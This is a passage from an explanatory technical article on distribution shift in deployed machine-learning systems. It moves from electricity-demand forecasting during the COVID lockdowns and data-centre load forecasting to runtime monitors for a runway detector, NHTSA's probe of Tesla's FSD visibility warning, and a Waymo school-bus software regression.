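Here y(t) is demand on day t at a given half-hour, f(x(t)) is the list of effects from the original model, and θ(t) is a list of ten multipliers. ε(t) is random noise in demand, and η(t) is the change in the multipliers from one day to the next. A standard algorithm, the Kalman filter, estimates the multipliers. Each day it compares the forecast with actual demand and adjusts the multipliers in the direction that would have reduced the error. How far it adjusts them depends on how uncertain they are compared with the noise. If the researchers assume that the multipliers rarely change, the filter attributes most of each error to noise and adjusts them slowly.

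In one version, they added a lot of uncertainty on the day the lockdown began, so the filter gave much more weight to the next few days of data.

The researchers also tried fine-tuning, which starts from the old model and adjusts all its coefficients slightly to fit recent data. No such data existed for the first days of the French lockdown, but Italy had locked down about a week earlier. The researchers fine-tuned an Italian model, scaled the changes in its coefficients by the ratio of French to Italian demand, and added them to the French model's coefficients. On the first two days, this model's root-mean-square error was 1,984 MW, compared with 3,005 MW for the fixed model and 2,674 MW for the Kalman filter with the added uncertainty.

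The table gives the average percentage error and, in brackets, the root-mean-square error in megawatts.

| Method | September to 15 March | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | 1.39 (1,085) | 4.83 (2,961) | 3.12 (1,753) |
| Kalman filter | 1.26 (979) | 3.66 (2,351) | 1.89 (1,002) |
| Kalman filter, uncertainty added at lockdown | – | 2.73 (1,902) | 1.62 (854) |
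| Fine-tuned on French data | – | 2.78 (1,917) | 1.80 (938) |
| Adjusted with Italian data only | – | 4.11 (2,364) | 6.09 (2,713) |
| Weighted combination of 12 forecasts | 1.28 (1,005) | 2.54 (1,636) | 1.49 (766) |

The Italian adjustment helped only briefly. In the second month, Italian demand recovered faster than French demand, and the adjusted model became worse than the fixed one.

The best results came from a combination that weighted each forecast by its recent accuracy. One of the forecasts came from the original model, run as if every day were a Saturday. Alone, it had an error of 6.09% in the first month, higher than that of the unadjusted model. But it was too low while the others were too high, and including it reduced the combination's error from 3.01% to 2.54%.

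By the second period, the combination's percentage error was close to its pre-pandemic level. But the study was retrospective, so the researchers already knew when the lockdown had started and that weekdays had come to resemble Saturdays. They also used measured temperatures, so the forecasting errors they reported don't include the effect of inaccurate weather forecasts.

### A competition with real deadlines

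A forecasting competition in early 2021 was a stricter test, because entrants had to submit each day's forecast before they received the actual demand. *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (de Vilmarest and Goude, 2021) describes the winning entry. The task was to forecast hourly demand 16 to 40 hours ahead for an undisclosed place with an average demand of 1.1 GW. The table gives average errors in megawatts for four kinds of model. All include a correction based on their own latest errors, and the adapted versions use a Kalman filter that assumes fairly large daily changes.

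| Model | Fixed, early 2020 | Fixed, early 2021 | Adapted, early 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past demand only | 27.0 | 14.6 | 14.3 |
| Linear regression | 19.9 | 22.8 | 11.2 |
| Generalised additive model | 19.3 | 22.7 | 12.4 |
| Small neural network | 20.6 | 16.7 | 12.4 |

Before the pandemic, the model that used only past demand was the least accurate of the four. A year later, it was the most accurate when the models were run without adaptation. It didn't use weather or calendar data, so it lost little accuracy when their relation to demand changed. Adaptation let the other three models make use of the weather again, and they all became more accurate than the model that used only past demand.

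The wrong kind of adaptation made forecasts worse. One version of the filter allowed a single break in March 2020 and assumed constant multipliers from then on. With this version, the neural network's error was 35.4 MW, more than twice that of the fixed network. A likely reason is that the filter gave the spring lockdown as much weight as the following winter.

### Speed against noise

A simpler method shows why no single speed of adaptation suits every period. Suppose a forecaster keeps a running estimate of demand at 8 p.m. and updates it once a day:

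new estimate = old estimate + α × (latest demand − old estimate)

The update weight α lies between 0 and 1. After a sudden change in demand, each daily update removes a fraction α of the remaining error, so (1 − α)ⁿ of the initial error is left after n days. With α = 0.1, the error falls below 10% of its initial size after 22 days, since 0.9²² is 9.8%. With α = 0.3, this takes 7 days, since 0.7⁷ is 8.2%.

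The faster estimate also follows more of the random variation. If each day's demand contains independent noise with variance σ², the variance V of the estimate eventually settles where an update leaves it unchanged:

V = (1 − α)²V + α²σ², so V = σ² × α / (2 − α)

| Update weight α | Days until a sudden error falls below 10% | Noise variance of the estimate, as a share of σ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 45 | 2.6% |
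| 0.1 | 22 | 5.3% |
| 0.3 | 7 | 17.6% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 33.3% |

Suppose a lockdown cuts demand by 6,000 MW and the daily noise has a standard deviation of 1,000 MW. A week later, the estimate with α = 0.1 is still about 2,870 MW too high, while the one with α = 0.3 is about 490 MW too high. In an ordinary year, the estimate with α = 0.3 is worse because noise gives it a standard deviation of 420 MW, compared with 229 MW for α = 0.1.

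A team that chooses α on ordinary data will therefore tend to adapt too slowly in a crisis. Obst and colleagues tested a related method that gives older observations exponentially less weight, and they chose the rate of decay using the last year of the training data. In the first month of lockdown, the method's error was 3.94%, below the fixed model's 4.83% but well above the 2.73% of the Kalman filter with added uncertainty.

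That filter did better because its update weight varied. In a version with a single multiplier and no later change, the weights after the lockdown date would be about 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. A sudden error would fall below 10% of its initial size after ten days, and the noise would keep shrinking afterwards. However, someone has to supply the date of the change. This was possible for the lockdowns because governments announced them, but most changes that a deployed system meets are unannounced.

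### Why this is harder in a car

Forecasters soon learn the actual demand, at almost no extra cost, because meters measure it. In the competition, some of the latest figures were two days old when forecasters needed them, which delayed the response to a change by two days. By contrast, if a car's pedestrian detector misses someone who steps back onto the kerb, the drive continues normally, and the car has no record of the error unless another sensor or a person notices it. Gas sensors fall in between, because a technician can check them against a reference gas, but only at intervals.

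The grid also tolerates errors better than a car does. Reserves cover the difference between forecast and actual demand, and in March 2020 experts had hours to correct the next day's forecast. A car that brakes too late for a pedestrian has no comparable reserve. Forecasts have little effect on how much electricity people use, so one bad forecast does not usually push the grid into unfamiliar conditions, as a steering error can do to a car.

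### How automatic updates go wrong

An updating model adjusts to faulty data just as it does to real changes. If a broken meter shows demand 5,000 MW too low, the estimate with α = 0.3 drops by 1,500 MW the next day. Engineers can reject implausible readings, but true readings also look implausible on the first day of a lockdown.

An unusual day can also distort later forecasts. In the competition, de Vilmarest and Goude lowered their forecast for Friday 5 February by up to about 4% because that date had regularly been unusual. To forecast the following Friday, they also had to correct the recorded demand for 5 February, because their models used demand from a week earlier as an input.

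Forgetting old data is a risk when conditions recur. With α = 0.1, last winter's observations have practically no weight in this winter's estimate. Obst and colleagues limited this forgetting by keeping the fitted curves and adapting only the multipliers. They also kept the French time-of-year effect unchanged when they transferred the Italian changes, because learning such an effect takes at least a year of data.

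Updating also replaces the version that engineers tested. The French model has ten multipliers for each of 48 half-hours, so a daily update can change 480 numbers. Tests of Monday's version are evidence about Tuesday's only if the changes are small or the engineers have also tested the updating rule. Engineers can store each version, run the original alongside it, and limit how far an update may move the forecast. Deciding when such changes need new approval is a separate matter for regulators.

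Manual changes can produce worse forecasts than the automatic procedure. De Vilmarest and Goude changed their method repeatedly during the 30-day competition, partly in response to a few good or bad days. They also found that a bug had affected two of their forecasts during the first week. Their final error was 10.84 MW, but it would have been 10.51 MW if they had kept their initial method, including the bug.

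### Data centres and answers that arrive years late

Grid planners now face another change in demand, but they must wait much longer to check their forecasts against actual demand than forecasters did during the lockdowns. According to *Forecasting for Large Loads* (2025), a report from ESIG, a group of energy-system specialists, US utilities expect peak demand to grow by about 166 GW, or 20%, by 2030, after two decades of little growth. Data centres account for roughly 55% of the expected increase.

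A forecast of next summer's peak gets one new result a year. If planners relied on the running estimate with α = 0.3, a sudden error would take seven years to fall below 10% of its original size. They have to make assumptions instead. NERC's *Assessment of Gaps in Existing Practices, Requirements, and Reliability Standards* (2026) lists what they are unsure of: when a data centre will connect, how fast its demand will grow, where it will level off and how it will vary through the day. Planners have no past data for some types of large customer. Developers also apply to connect in several areas, which inflates the total.

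PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, publishes one of the few direct comparisons of forecast and actual data-centre load. Its *Load Forecast Accuracy Report* (2026) gives both figures for four zones in July 2025. Utilities submitted the actual data-centre loads, but Boyd (2026) notes in *Data Center Accuracy Report* that the forecasts may also include other customers.

| Zone | Forecast peak (MW) | Actual peak (MW) | Forecast error |
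|---|---|---|---|
| Dominion (mainly Virginia) | 4,970 | 5,563 | 11% too low |
| American Electric Power | 1,761 | 1,726 | 2% too high |
| Commonwealth Edison (Chicago area) | 546 | 623 | 12% too low |
| Public Service Electric & Gas (New Jersey) | 289 | 255 | 13% too high |

Most of the other ten zones have no historical data, in some cases because their first large data centres are expected only in later years. The errors in the table are also for a forecast less than a year ahead, so they are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts for 2030 will be.

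The long-term forecasts may err in the other direction. The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents consumers, objected that utilities' requests for 2028 added up to 32 GW of data centres in PJM's area alone. At about $30 billion per gigawatt, building them would cost roughly $1 trillion. Unless a utility can support other figures, PJM (2026) assumes that a new site will use 70% of its planned capacity and take at least 36 months to reach full demand, so a 1,000 MW project counts as 700 MW three years or more after it opens. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) reports that PJM's vetting rules lowered its forecast of peak demand through 2032. People set PJM's assumptions about new sites, so a wrong one is a planning error, not a failure of a learned component. Machine learning cannot replace these assumptions until enough data centres have a record of demand.

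Next-day forecasts are in a better position. PJM's error for hourly peaks was 1.17% in November 2025, according to RTO Insider, although PJM overestimated demand during a winter storm in late January 2026. Neither result isolates the effect of data centres, but data centres can change the relationships that short-term models learn. *Long-Term Operational Planning Using Scenario-Based System Load Forecasting* (2026) puts Dominion's data-centre load at about 5 GW, or 15–20% of its demand, and notes that this load responds little to temperature outside the summer. As it grows, total demand on an equally mild morning is higher, and each one-degree drop in temperature raises that demand by a smaller percentage.

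NERC cut its forecast of Texas demand for summer 2026 by 1.9 GW, or 2.3%. Utility Dive attributes the cut to updated models of how data centres respond during peak demand.

Some changes in demand are too fast for any daily update. When the voltage dips briefly, a data centre may switch to its own backup power and stop drawing from the grid within seconds. In 2025, two such events each removed more than 1,000 MW of demand, according to the American Public Power Association. An operator who shuts down generators in response may then run short when the data centres reconnect. In a guideline, NERC recommends that operators plan reserves for the largest likely loss of demand, as they already do for the loss of a generator. NERC also wants data centres to supply their own forecasts, from five minutes to seven days ahead, because their owners know best what they will run. When the guideline was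 written, NERC's standards did not require most data centres to do this.

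## Detecting unfamiliar inputs: a runway-landing experiment and Tesla's camera warning

A grid forecaster can check a forecast against electricity meter readings within a day or two, but software that steers by camera may have to act within a second, before anyone can check its output. Engineers therefore add a runtime monitor, a separate check that runs during operation and raises an alarm when the learned component may be unreliable. The alarm triggers a fallback, such as slowing down, stopping or handing control to a person.

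*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of monitor on a single task, detecting the runway in the view from a landing aircraft. Landing software can calculate the aircraft's position from where the runway appears in the image, so an error in locating the runway can cause an error in the calculated position.

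### Three monitors for one detector

The detector was YOLOv5-n, a small, fast object-detection network. Its training images came from LARD, a public dataset of runway views, most of them generated with Google Earth Studio. The researchers kept only the 7,868 of 12,212 training images (64%) that fell inside the task's operating domain. They split these by runway, because images of one runway are so alike that a random split would have put near-copies in both the training and validation sets. This gave them 6,410 training images of 22 runways and 1,458 validation images of five others.

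The operating-conditions monitor checks whether the aircraft is on a normal approach. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway (about 150 metres to 5.6 km), on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and no more than 4 degrees to either side. Its roll, pitch and yaw must also be within set limits. In service, GPS and inertial sensors could supply these measurements. The monitor consists of explicit rules, so engineers can verify it like other software. The operating domain is also limited to clear daylight without fog or rain, but the dataset has no weather records, so the monitor could not check this condition.

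The input monitor compares each image with the training images. It reduces the image to four numbers: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. For each number, the researchers fitted a curve to the values in the training images and marked the extremes, using a cut-off such as 1%. If any of the four is extreme, the monitor rejects the image before the detector runs.

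The model monitor checks for abnormal behaviour in the detector itself. The network's last layer before the output produces a list of numbers for every runway the network detects. The researchers collected these lists for correct detections in the training images and sorted them into groups. They then enclosed each group in a box, which is a range for each number in the list. In use, the monitor rejects a detection if its list lies outside all the boxes.

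Many researchers call both of the last two methods "out-of-distribution detection". Dario and colleagues separate them because a network can produce correct outputs for some unfamiliar images and wrong outputs for images much like the ones it learned from.

### How many errors the monitors caught

A detection counted as correct only if the overlap between the predicted box and the true one was at least 70% of the area they covered together. If the detector missed the runway or reported a box that matched no runway, the whole image counted as an error. The researchers then calculated three measures for each monitor, all as shares of the total number of images:

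- **Safety gain:** images with an error that the monitor rejected
- **Residual hazard:** images with an error that the monitor accepted
- **Availability cost:** images without an error that the monitor rejected

The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways. Without a monitor, the detector made errors on 20.2% of the images. The researchers also report that it found 78.1% of the runways. With one runway per image, that would mean errors on at least 21.9%, so the two figures may come from slightly different settings. The table's last column, calculated from the others, gives the share of rejected images that contained an error.

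| Monitors | Safety gain (%) | Residual hazard (%) | Availability cost (%) | Errors among rejected images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | – |
| Operating conditions | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22 |
| Input | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 21 |
| Model | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 38 |
| Operating conditions and input | 7.4 | 12.7 | 27.5 | 21 |
| Operating conditions and model | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 27 |
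| Input and model | 7.1 | 13.1 | 20.2 | 26 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 24 |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement each other. Together they caught 48% of the errors, more than twice as many as any one alone.

The error rates among accepted images, in the last column, are less encouraging. Since 20% of all the images contained an error, a monitor that rejected images at random would score about 20%. The operating-conditions and input monitors did barely better than that, and only the model monitor did much better. All three together rejected 41% of the images, yet the error rate among the images they accepted was still 17.7%.

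The operating-conditions monitor scored low partly because of the measure used. When the monitor rejects an image taken outside the normal approach path, the measure counts this as a loss if the detector was correct, even though the system is not supposed to work there. An aviation authority might want the monitor to reject that image however well the detector did.

In a second test, the researchers altered every test image in 15 ways, using excess brightness, defocus blur, frosted blur, fog and random noise at three severities each. The recorded position of the aircraft stayed the same, so the operating-conditions monitor could not have detected the changes. The table shows the other two monitors' results for five of the 15 alterations, again as percentages of all images.

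| Alteration | Errors without a monitor | Input monitor: safety gain | Input monitor: availability cost | Model monitor: safety gain | Model monitor: availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24.2 | 8.9 | 31.1 | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| Heavy fog | 29.3 | 28.1 | 66.6 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| Medium excess brightness | 45.1 | 44.6 | 53.7 | 12.8 | 9.0 |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6 | 6.0 | 13.4 | 6.2 | 10.8 |
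| Strong noise | 81.6 | 81.6 | 18.4 | 4.7 | 8.5 |

In heavy fog, the input monitor caught nearly every error by rejecting 95% of the images, but the detector had been correct on 70% of the rejected images. Under strong noise, the monitor rejected everything. Dario and colleagues consider these rejection rates acceptable because such conditions are fairly rare. But fog can cover an airport for hours, and the landing system would be practically unusable until it cleared.

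The model monitor did much worse under strong noise, catching errors on 4.7% of the images and missing them on 76.9%. The researchers point out that it depends on the same network as the detector, so the same disturbance affects both. Another likely reason is that the monitor examines the runways the network detects, so it has nothing to examine when the network detects none in a noisy image. The researchers recommend using the input monitor first to remove clearly unfamiliar images.

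All the images were synthetic, so the results have the same limits as the simulated robot tests. Even so, Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reduce availability too much for safety-critical use.

### Where to set the threshold

Every monitor of this kind needs a threshold. Many detectors use a distance. They convert each image into a list of numbers, known as features, and score a new image by how far its features lie from those of the nearest training images. A conformal detector converts such scores into alarms with a known false-alarm rate. The procedure has five steps:

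1. Engineers choose a score, such as the distance from an image to its tenth-nearest training image.
2. They set aside some ordinary images that played no part in training, say 999 of them, and calculate the score of each. These are the calibration images.
3. They choose the false-alarm rate α that they will accept, say 1%.
4. For each new image, the software counts the calibration images that score at least as high and calculates p = (1 + count) / (999 + 1).
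5. If p is at most α, the alarm sounds.

With these numbers, the alarm sounds when nine or fewer calibration images score at least as high as the new one, which means the new image's score is above the tenth-highest calibration score. If that threshold is 4.2, an image scoring 4.5 sets off the alarm and one scoring 4.0 does not.

If the new image is ordinary, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. The alarm sounds for the top ten places, so the probability of a false alarm is 10/1,000, or 1%. Ties can only lower this probability. The argument does not depend on the shape of the distribution or the quality of the features.

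It does depend on exchangeability, which means that the new image and the calibration images could swap places without changing any probabilities. Successive video frames are not exchangeable with images from many separate flights, because each frame looks almost like the one before. Images from a new airport are also not exchangeable with images from a few old ones. The runway researchers had 1,458 validation images but only five validation runways. If the images of a runway are so alike that they count as one observation, the lowest possible p is 1/(5 + 1), or about 17%, so an alarm with a 1% threshold could never sound.

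The 1% is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn. With a particular set of 999 independent images, the actual false-alarm rate will usually be between about 0.5% and 1.7%.

In the runway experiment, the input monitor rejected 19% of the unaltered test images. If its limits cut off 1% of the training images at each end of the range for each of the four numbers, it should reject at most 8% of similar images. The rate may have been higher because the new runways looked different from the 22 in the training data, or because the fitted curves were poor. Some of the test images also came from outside the normal approach path.

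Even a valid guarantee limits only the rate of false alarms. A device that ignored the camera and sounded an alarm at random for 1% of images would satisfy it. To learn how many unfamiliar images a detector catches, engineers have to test it on unfamiliar images, and they can collect only the kinds they have thought of.

### When 99 alarms in 100 are false

A detector can have excellent error rates and still give alarms that are nearly always false. Suppose it catches 95% of unfamiliar frames and raises a false alarm on 1% of familiar ones, and one frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar. In a million frames:

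| | Frames | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 95 |
| Familiar | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are true, which is 0.94%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

P(unfamiliar | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.0001) / (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0094

At 30 frames a second, a million frames is a little over nine hours of driving, so the driver would get about 18 false alarms a minute.

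For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 familiar frames, with no loss of detection. Raising the threshold also lowers the detection rate, so the engineers would need a better score as well as a higher threshold. They would also need more calibration data, because the lowest p-value a conformal detector can produce with n calibration images is 1/(n + 1). A rate of one in 10,500 therefore requires more than 10,000 independent images.

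They could instead require three alarms in a row. If frames were independent, the chance of a false alarm on any three frames would drop from 1% to one in a million, while the chance of catching three unfamiliar frames in a row would drop only to 86%. In practice, the low sun or tunnel entrance that causes one false alarm is usually still in view in the next frame, so the false-alarm rate drops less.

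The harm from a false alarm depends on the fallback. Needless braking can cause a rear-end collision. Drivers who get frequent false warnings learn to ignore them, and robotaxis that call a remote assistant after each alarm can overload those assistants. Lin and Lee cite medical monitors, whose overcautious alarms have caused alarm fatigue and endangered patients.

### Changes that the features do not show

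The input monitor mostly missed frosted blur at medium severity. The blur nearly doubled the detector's error rate, from 20.2% to 38.6%, but the monitor rejected only 19.4% of the blurred images, compared with 19.1% of unaltered ones. The blur seems to have left brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges mostly within their usual ranges.

A simpler case is an image turned upside down. All four numbers stay practically the same, because none of them depends on where things are in the image. If two images have the same features, any score based only on those features will be the same for both, so no threshold can separate them. A lorry parked on the runway might also go unnoticed, since it covers few pixels and changes the averages very little.

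Features from a deep network can represent much more than these four numbers, and Dario and colleagues note that detecting new kinds of content requires methods complex enough to interpret it. But if a network learned only to find runways, its training did not require it to keep information about lorries, so its features might be almost the same with or without a lorry in the image.

Better features would not have helped with the ageing gas sensors or the French lockdown, because the inputs looked ordinary but the correct outputs for them had changed. A monitor can detect such changes only if it has some information about outcomes.

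### Monitoring safety instead of unfamiliarity

Lin and Lee argue that researchers have concentrated too much on "detect and abstain", in which a system stops trusting its learned component when it detects distribution shift. They object that many shifts are harmless, so the system gives up control unnecessarily, and that when no person is there to take over, abstaining means doing nothing, which may be dangerous. A landing aircraft cannot pause while someone examines an unfamiliar image. Lin and Lee instead propose "monitor and recover", in which the system predicts whether it is about to break a safety requirement and repairs its inputs so that it can keep working.

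Their example safety monitor predicts the system's path over the next few moments and calculates the margin by which the system will meet a requirement. Suppose a car must stay at least 2 metres from every obstacle, and the monitor predicts that it will come no closer than 3.5 metres, a margin of 1.5 metres. If past predictions suggest that the prediction could be wrong by up to 1 metre, the true margin is probably between 0.5 and 2.5 metres, and no alarm sounds. If it could be wrong by 2 metres, the range extends to −0.5 metres, and the monitor raises an alarm. An unfamiliar road surface would not trigger the alarm unless the car was also likely to get too close to something.

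The monitor sets the width of this range by adaptive conformal prediction, which does not assume that new data resembles old data. In the standard version of the method, the software compares each prediction with what actually happened and then updates a working error level a:

a(t + 1) = a(t) + γ × (α − e(t))

Here α is the share of outcomes that may fall outside the range, e(t) is 1 if the latest outcome fell outside and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. A smaller a gives a wider range. With α = 5% and γ = 0.05, each miss lowers a by 4.75 percentage points and each success raises it by 0.25 points. After several misses, the range can become so wide that it includes every possible outcome, and the alarm then sounds constantly.

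The method's guarantee holds under any distribution shift, but it is useful mainly over the long run. With these settings, the share of misses over T predictions is within 20/T of the 5% target. That margin is 2 percentage points after 1,000 predictions, but 20 points after 100, which is too wide to guarantee much. At ten predictions a second, 100 predictions take ten seconds, and a crash can develop in less time.

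In simulated self-driving cars, the monitor caught most violations in time, even under distribution shift. Updating the path predictor during operation reduced false alarms. Lin and Lee write that the method must become more efficient to run in real time.

For recovery, they describe software that applies a series of corrections to an image, such as removing noise or evening out the brightness, until it looks more like the training images. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) determines which corrections to apply, and the image classifier needs no retraining. In tests on changed weather and damaged images, this restored part of the classifiers' lost accuracy. The tests did not include a physical system.

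Both ideas depend on information that a camera may lose. If glare has turned part of an image pure white, no correction can restore the car that was there. A safety monitor needs the positions of obstacles, and if it gets them from the same camera as the driving software, it cannot predict a collision with a vehicle that the camera does not show. A system with no other sensor then has to detect that its view is impaired and warn someone in time.

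### Tesla's camera warning

US regulators are investigating whether Tesla's driver-assistance system does this well enough. Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it and remains responsible for the car. It relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to move away from combining cameras with radar in mid-2021, it sent its cars a software update with a "degradation detection system". This runtime monitor should detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras, so that the driver can take over.

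On 28 November 2023, a Tesla with FSD engaged was involved in a fatal crash in reduced visibility. Tesla reported the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the warning system the next day. NHTSA gives both dates but does not say that the crash prompted the update.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024, after reports of four crashes. Its opening summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), covers about 2.4 million vehicles and describes the problem broadly, as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. On 18 March 2026, the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis of an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) narrows the alleged defect to the warning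 system, which may fail to detect poor visibility and to warn the driver appropriately.

An engineering analysis is a step NHTSA must take before it can seek a recall, according to Chakraborty (2026), citing Reuters. Electrek (2026) describes it as the last stage before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall. It is not a finding that a defect exists.

NHTSA has counted nine crashes, with one death and one injury. In the crashes that it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. These observations are based on the evidence so far. The agency is still examining a broader concern that both the original and the updated warning system fail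 in glare and in airborne dust or fog. It is also studying six more recent incidents that may be related.

Tesla estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. This is the company's own analysis, made after the crashes, and affecting a crash does not necessarily mean preventing it. Even if the estimate is right, it gives no reason to think that the update would have helped in the other six. In March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

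Nine crashes don't establish a failure rate either. NHTSA believes they may be an undercount because Tesla said gaps in its data and labelling prevented it from consistently identifying all such crashes. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how far these cars had driven with FSD in fog, glare and dust, and how often the warning had worked.

A warning can be correct and still come too late. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 112 metres to stop from 110 km/h. At that speed, the car covers that distance in 3.7 seconds, so a warning 2 seconds before it reaches a stationary vehicle would meet a requirement to detect fog but would not let the driver stop in time.

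### The July 2026 information request

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a list of 24 requests, with penalties of up to $27,874 a day for failing to answer. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks for many of the numbers that anyone would need to judge a monitor. For two versions of the warning software, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", Tesla has to provide:

- the size of the training, validation and test datasets, and how many examples involve fog, glare or dust
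- the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms, missed cases and correct silences
- the threshold that triggers the software, with the date and reason for any change to it

The questions about training data suggest that the warning system is at least partly learned, but NHTSA has not published a description of how it works.

NHTSA also asks how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how far away the cameras can detect objects in fog, smoke and glare compared with clear conditions. It requests the monthly mileage driven with FSD as well.

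Several of NHTSA's questions concern the balance between false alarms and missed detections. The agency asks Tesla to list every change since April 2023 that was meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and to state whether each one led to more missed detections. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. These changes make false alerts less annoying, but they may also make drivers less likely to notice a real one. Tesla's reasons are not in the public filings.

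Another request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the company had submitted earlier. NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to the changes in the warning system and to what Tesla understood about the limits of using cameras alone. The agency has not published the document's contents, and the title alone is not evidence that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

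According to NHTSA, Tesla said in an April 2025 earnings call that a method called "direct photon-counting" eliminates the loss of camera performance caused by glare. The agency has asked for test results and a list of the cars that can use the method. Even if the claim is true, fog and dust are a different problem because they scatter light before it reaches the lens.

Tesla generally defends FSD by saying it has repeatedly told drivers that the system cannot drive the car by itself and that they must be ready to intervene at all times, according to a Newsday report on a separate investigation. This defence bears on who is responsible for a crash, but not on how well the warning works. NHTSA also questions whether drivers received a consistent message. In the agency's view, the circumstances of the nine crashes indicate that drivers may not have known that FSD had reached its limits or that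 they had to step in. It asks Tesla to assess the accuracy of 15 public statements, including a post by the company's chief executive, Elon Musk, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions".

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those about "Radar Saves Us", photon counting, false braking and the details of each crash. The requests about training data, error counts and the change to the alert kept the original deadline. As of early December 2026, NHTSA does not appear to have announced a recall or closed the case, and Tesla's answers do not appear to be public.

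## Waymo robotaxis, 2025 to 2026: new conditions, new software and repeated recalls

Tesla's camera warning relies on a driver who can take over. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, runs robotaxis with nobody at the wheel, so the software has to handle an unfamiliar situation itself, stop, or get remote advice from a person. The fleet also drives enough for rare situations to come up regularly. In October 2025, NHTSA noted that Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles (160 million km) that July and were adding about two million miles a week.

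From December 2025 to November 2026, Waymo filed at least five recalls. Waymo owns the cars, so it carried out the recalls itself through new software or new operating limits. It left the field for the cause of the defect blank in its NHTSA reports on school buses, floods and freeway construction. It explained some of the faults elsewhere in the reports, but did not state whether the parts involved were learned. Any claim that a learned component failed in these events is therefore an inference.

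### A new release and stopped school buses

In Texas, drivers who approach a school bus with its stop signals on must stop and stay stopped. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too soon.

Waymo's explanation appears in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had long included features that keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August, which Waymo deployed broadly in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, it sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The older features then made the car drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out.

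The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph (8 km/h) for a bus and then continued. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the interaction. Waymo installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November, about two months after the release had spread. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The recall, filed on 10 December, covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix.

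The fix stopped the software from prioritizing clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. As Waymo describes it, the fix changed the car's priorities, so the software may still have made the faulty predictions, but they could no longer cause the car to move in this situation.

### How an update to one part can disturb another

A regression is a fault that an update introduces into something that used to work. Engineers at Google explained why machine learning is prone to regressions in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), summing up the problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". When one model's output is another component's input, retraining the model changes that component's input, even if nothing outside the system has changed.

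Improving one model can also make another less accurate. Suppose a model always predicts other cars' speeds 10% too low, and a braking model has learned to compensate. If engineers correct the speed model, the braking model keeps compensating and now overestimates every speed. Sculley and colleagues suggested keeping a fixed version of the speed model for the braking model to use until engineers have checked the new version. But the fixed version becomes outdated, and someone has to maintain both.

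If the second component is learned, this is distribution shift from inside the system. If it is a written rule, it has no training data, but engineers may still have chosen its thresholds to suit the old outputs. Waymo has not disclosed whether its priority-vehicle features are learned or written rules.

Average accuracy can hide a regression. In this invented example, engineers compare two versions of a predictor on 1,000 encounters with stopped vehicles:

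| | Encounters | Errors, old version | Errors, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Other vehicles | 990 | 50 | 25 |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 30 |

The new version makes 40% fewer errors overall, but it is wrong at half of the school buses, where the old version was always right. A team that looks only at the total would release it. To catch the problem, the team would need a separate result for school buses and far more than ten examples. They would also have to test the whole car, because a wrong prediction can cause harm only if another component acts on it.

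### School buses after the fix

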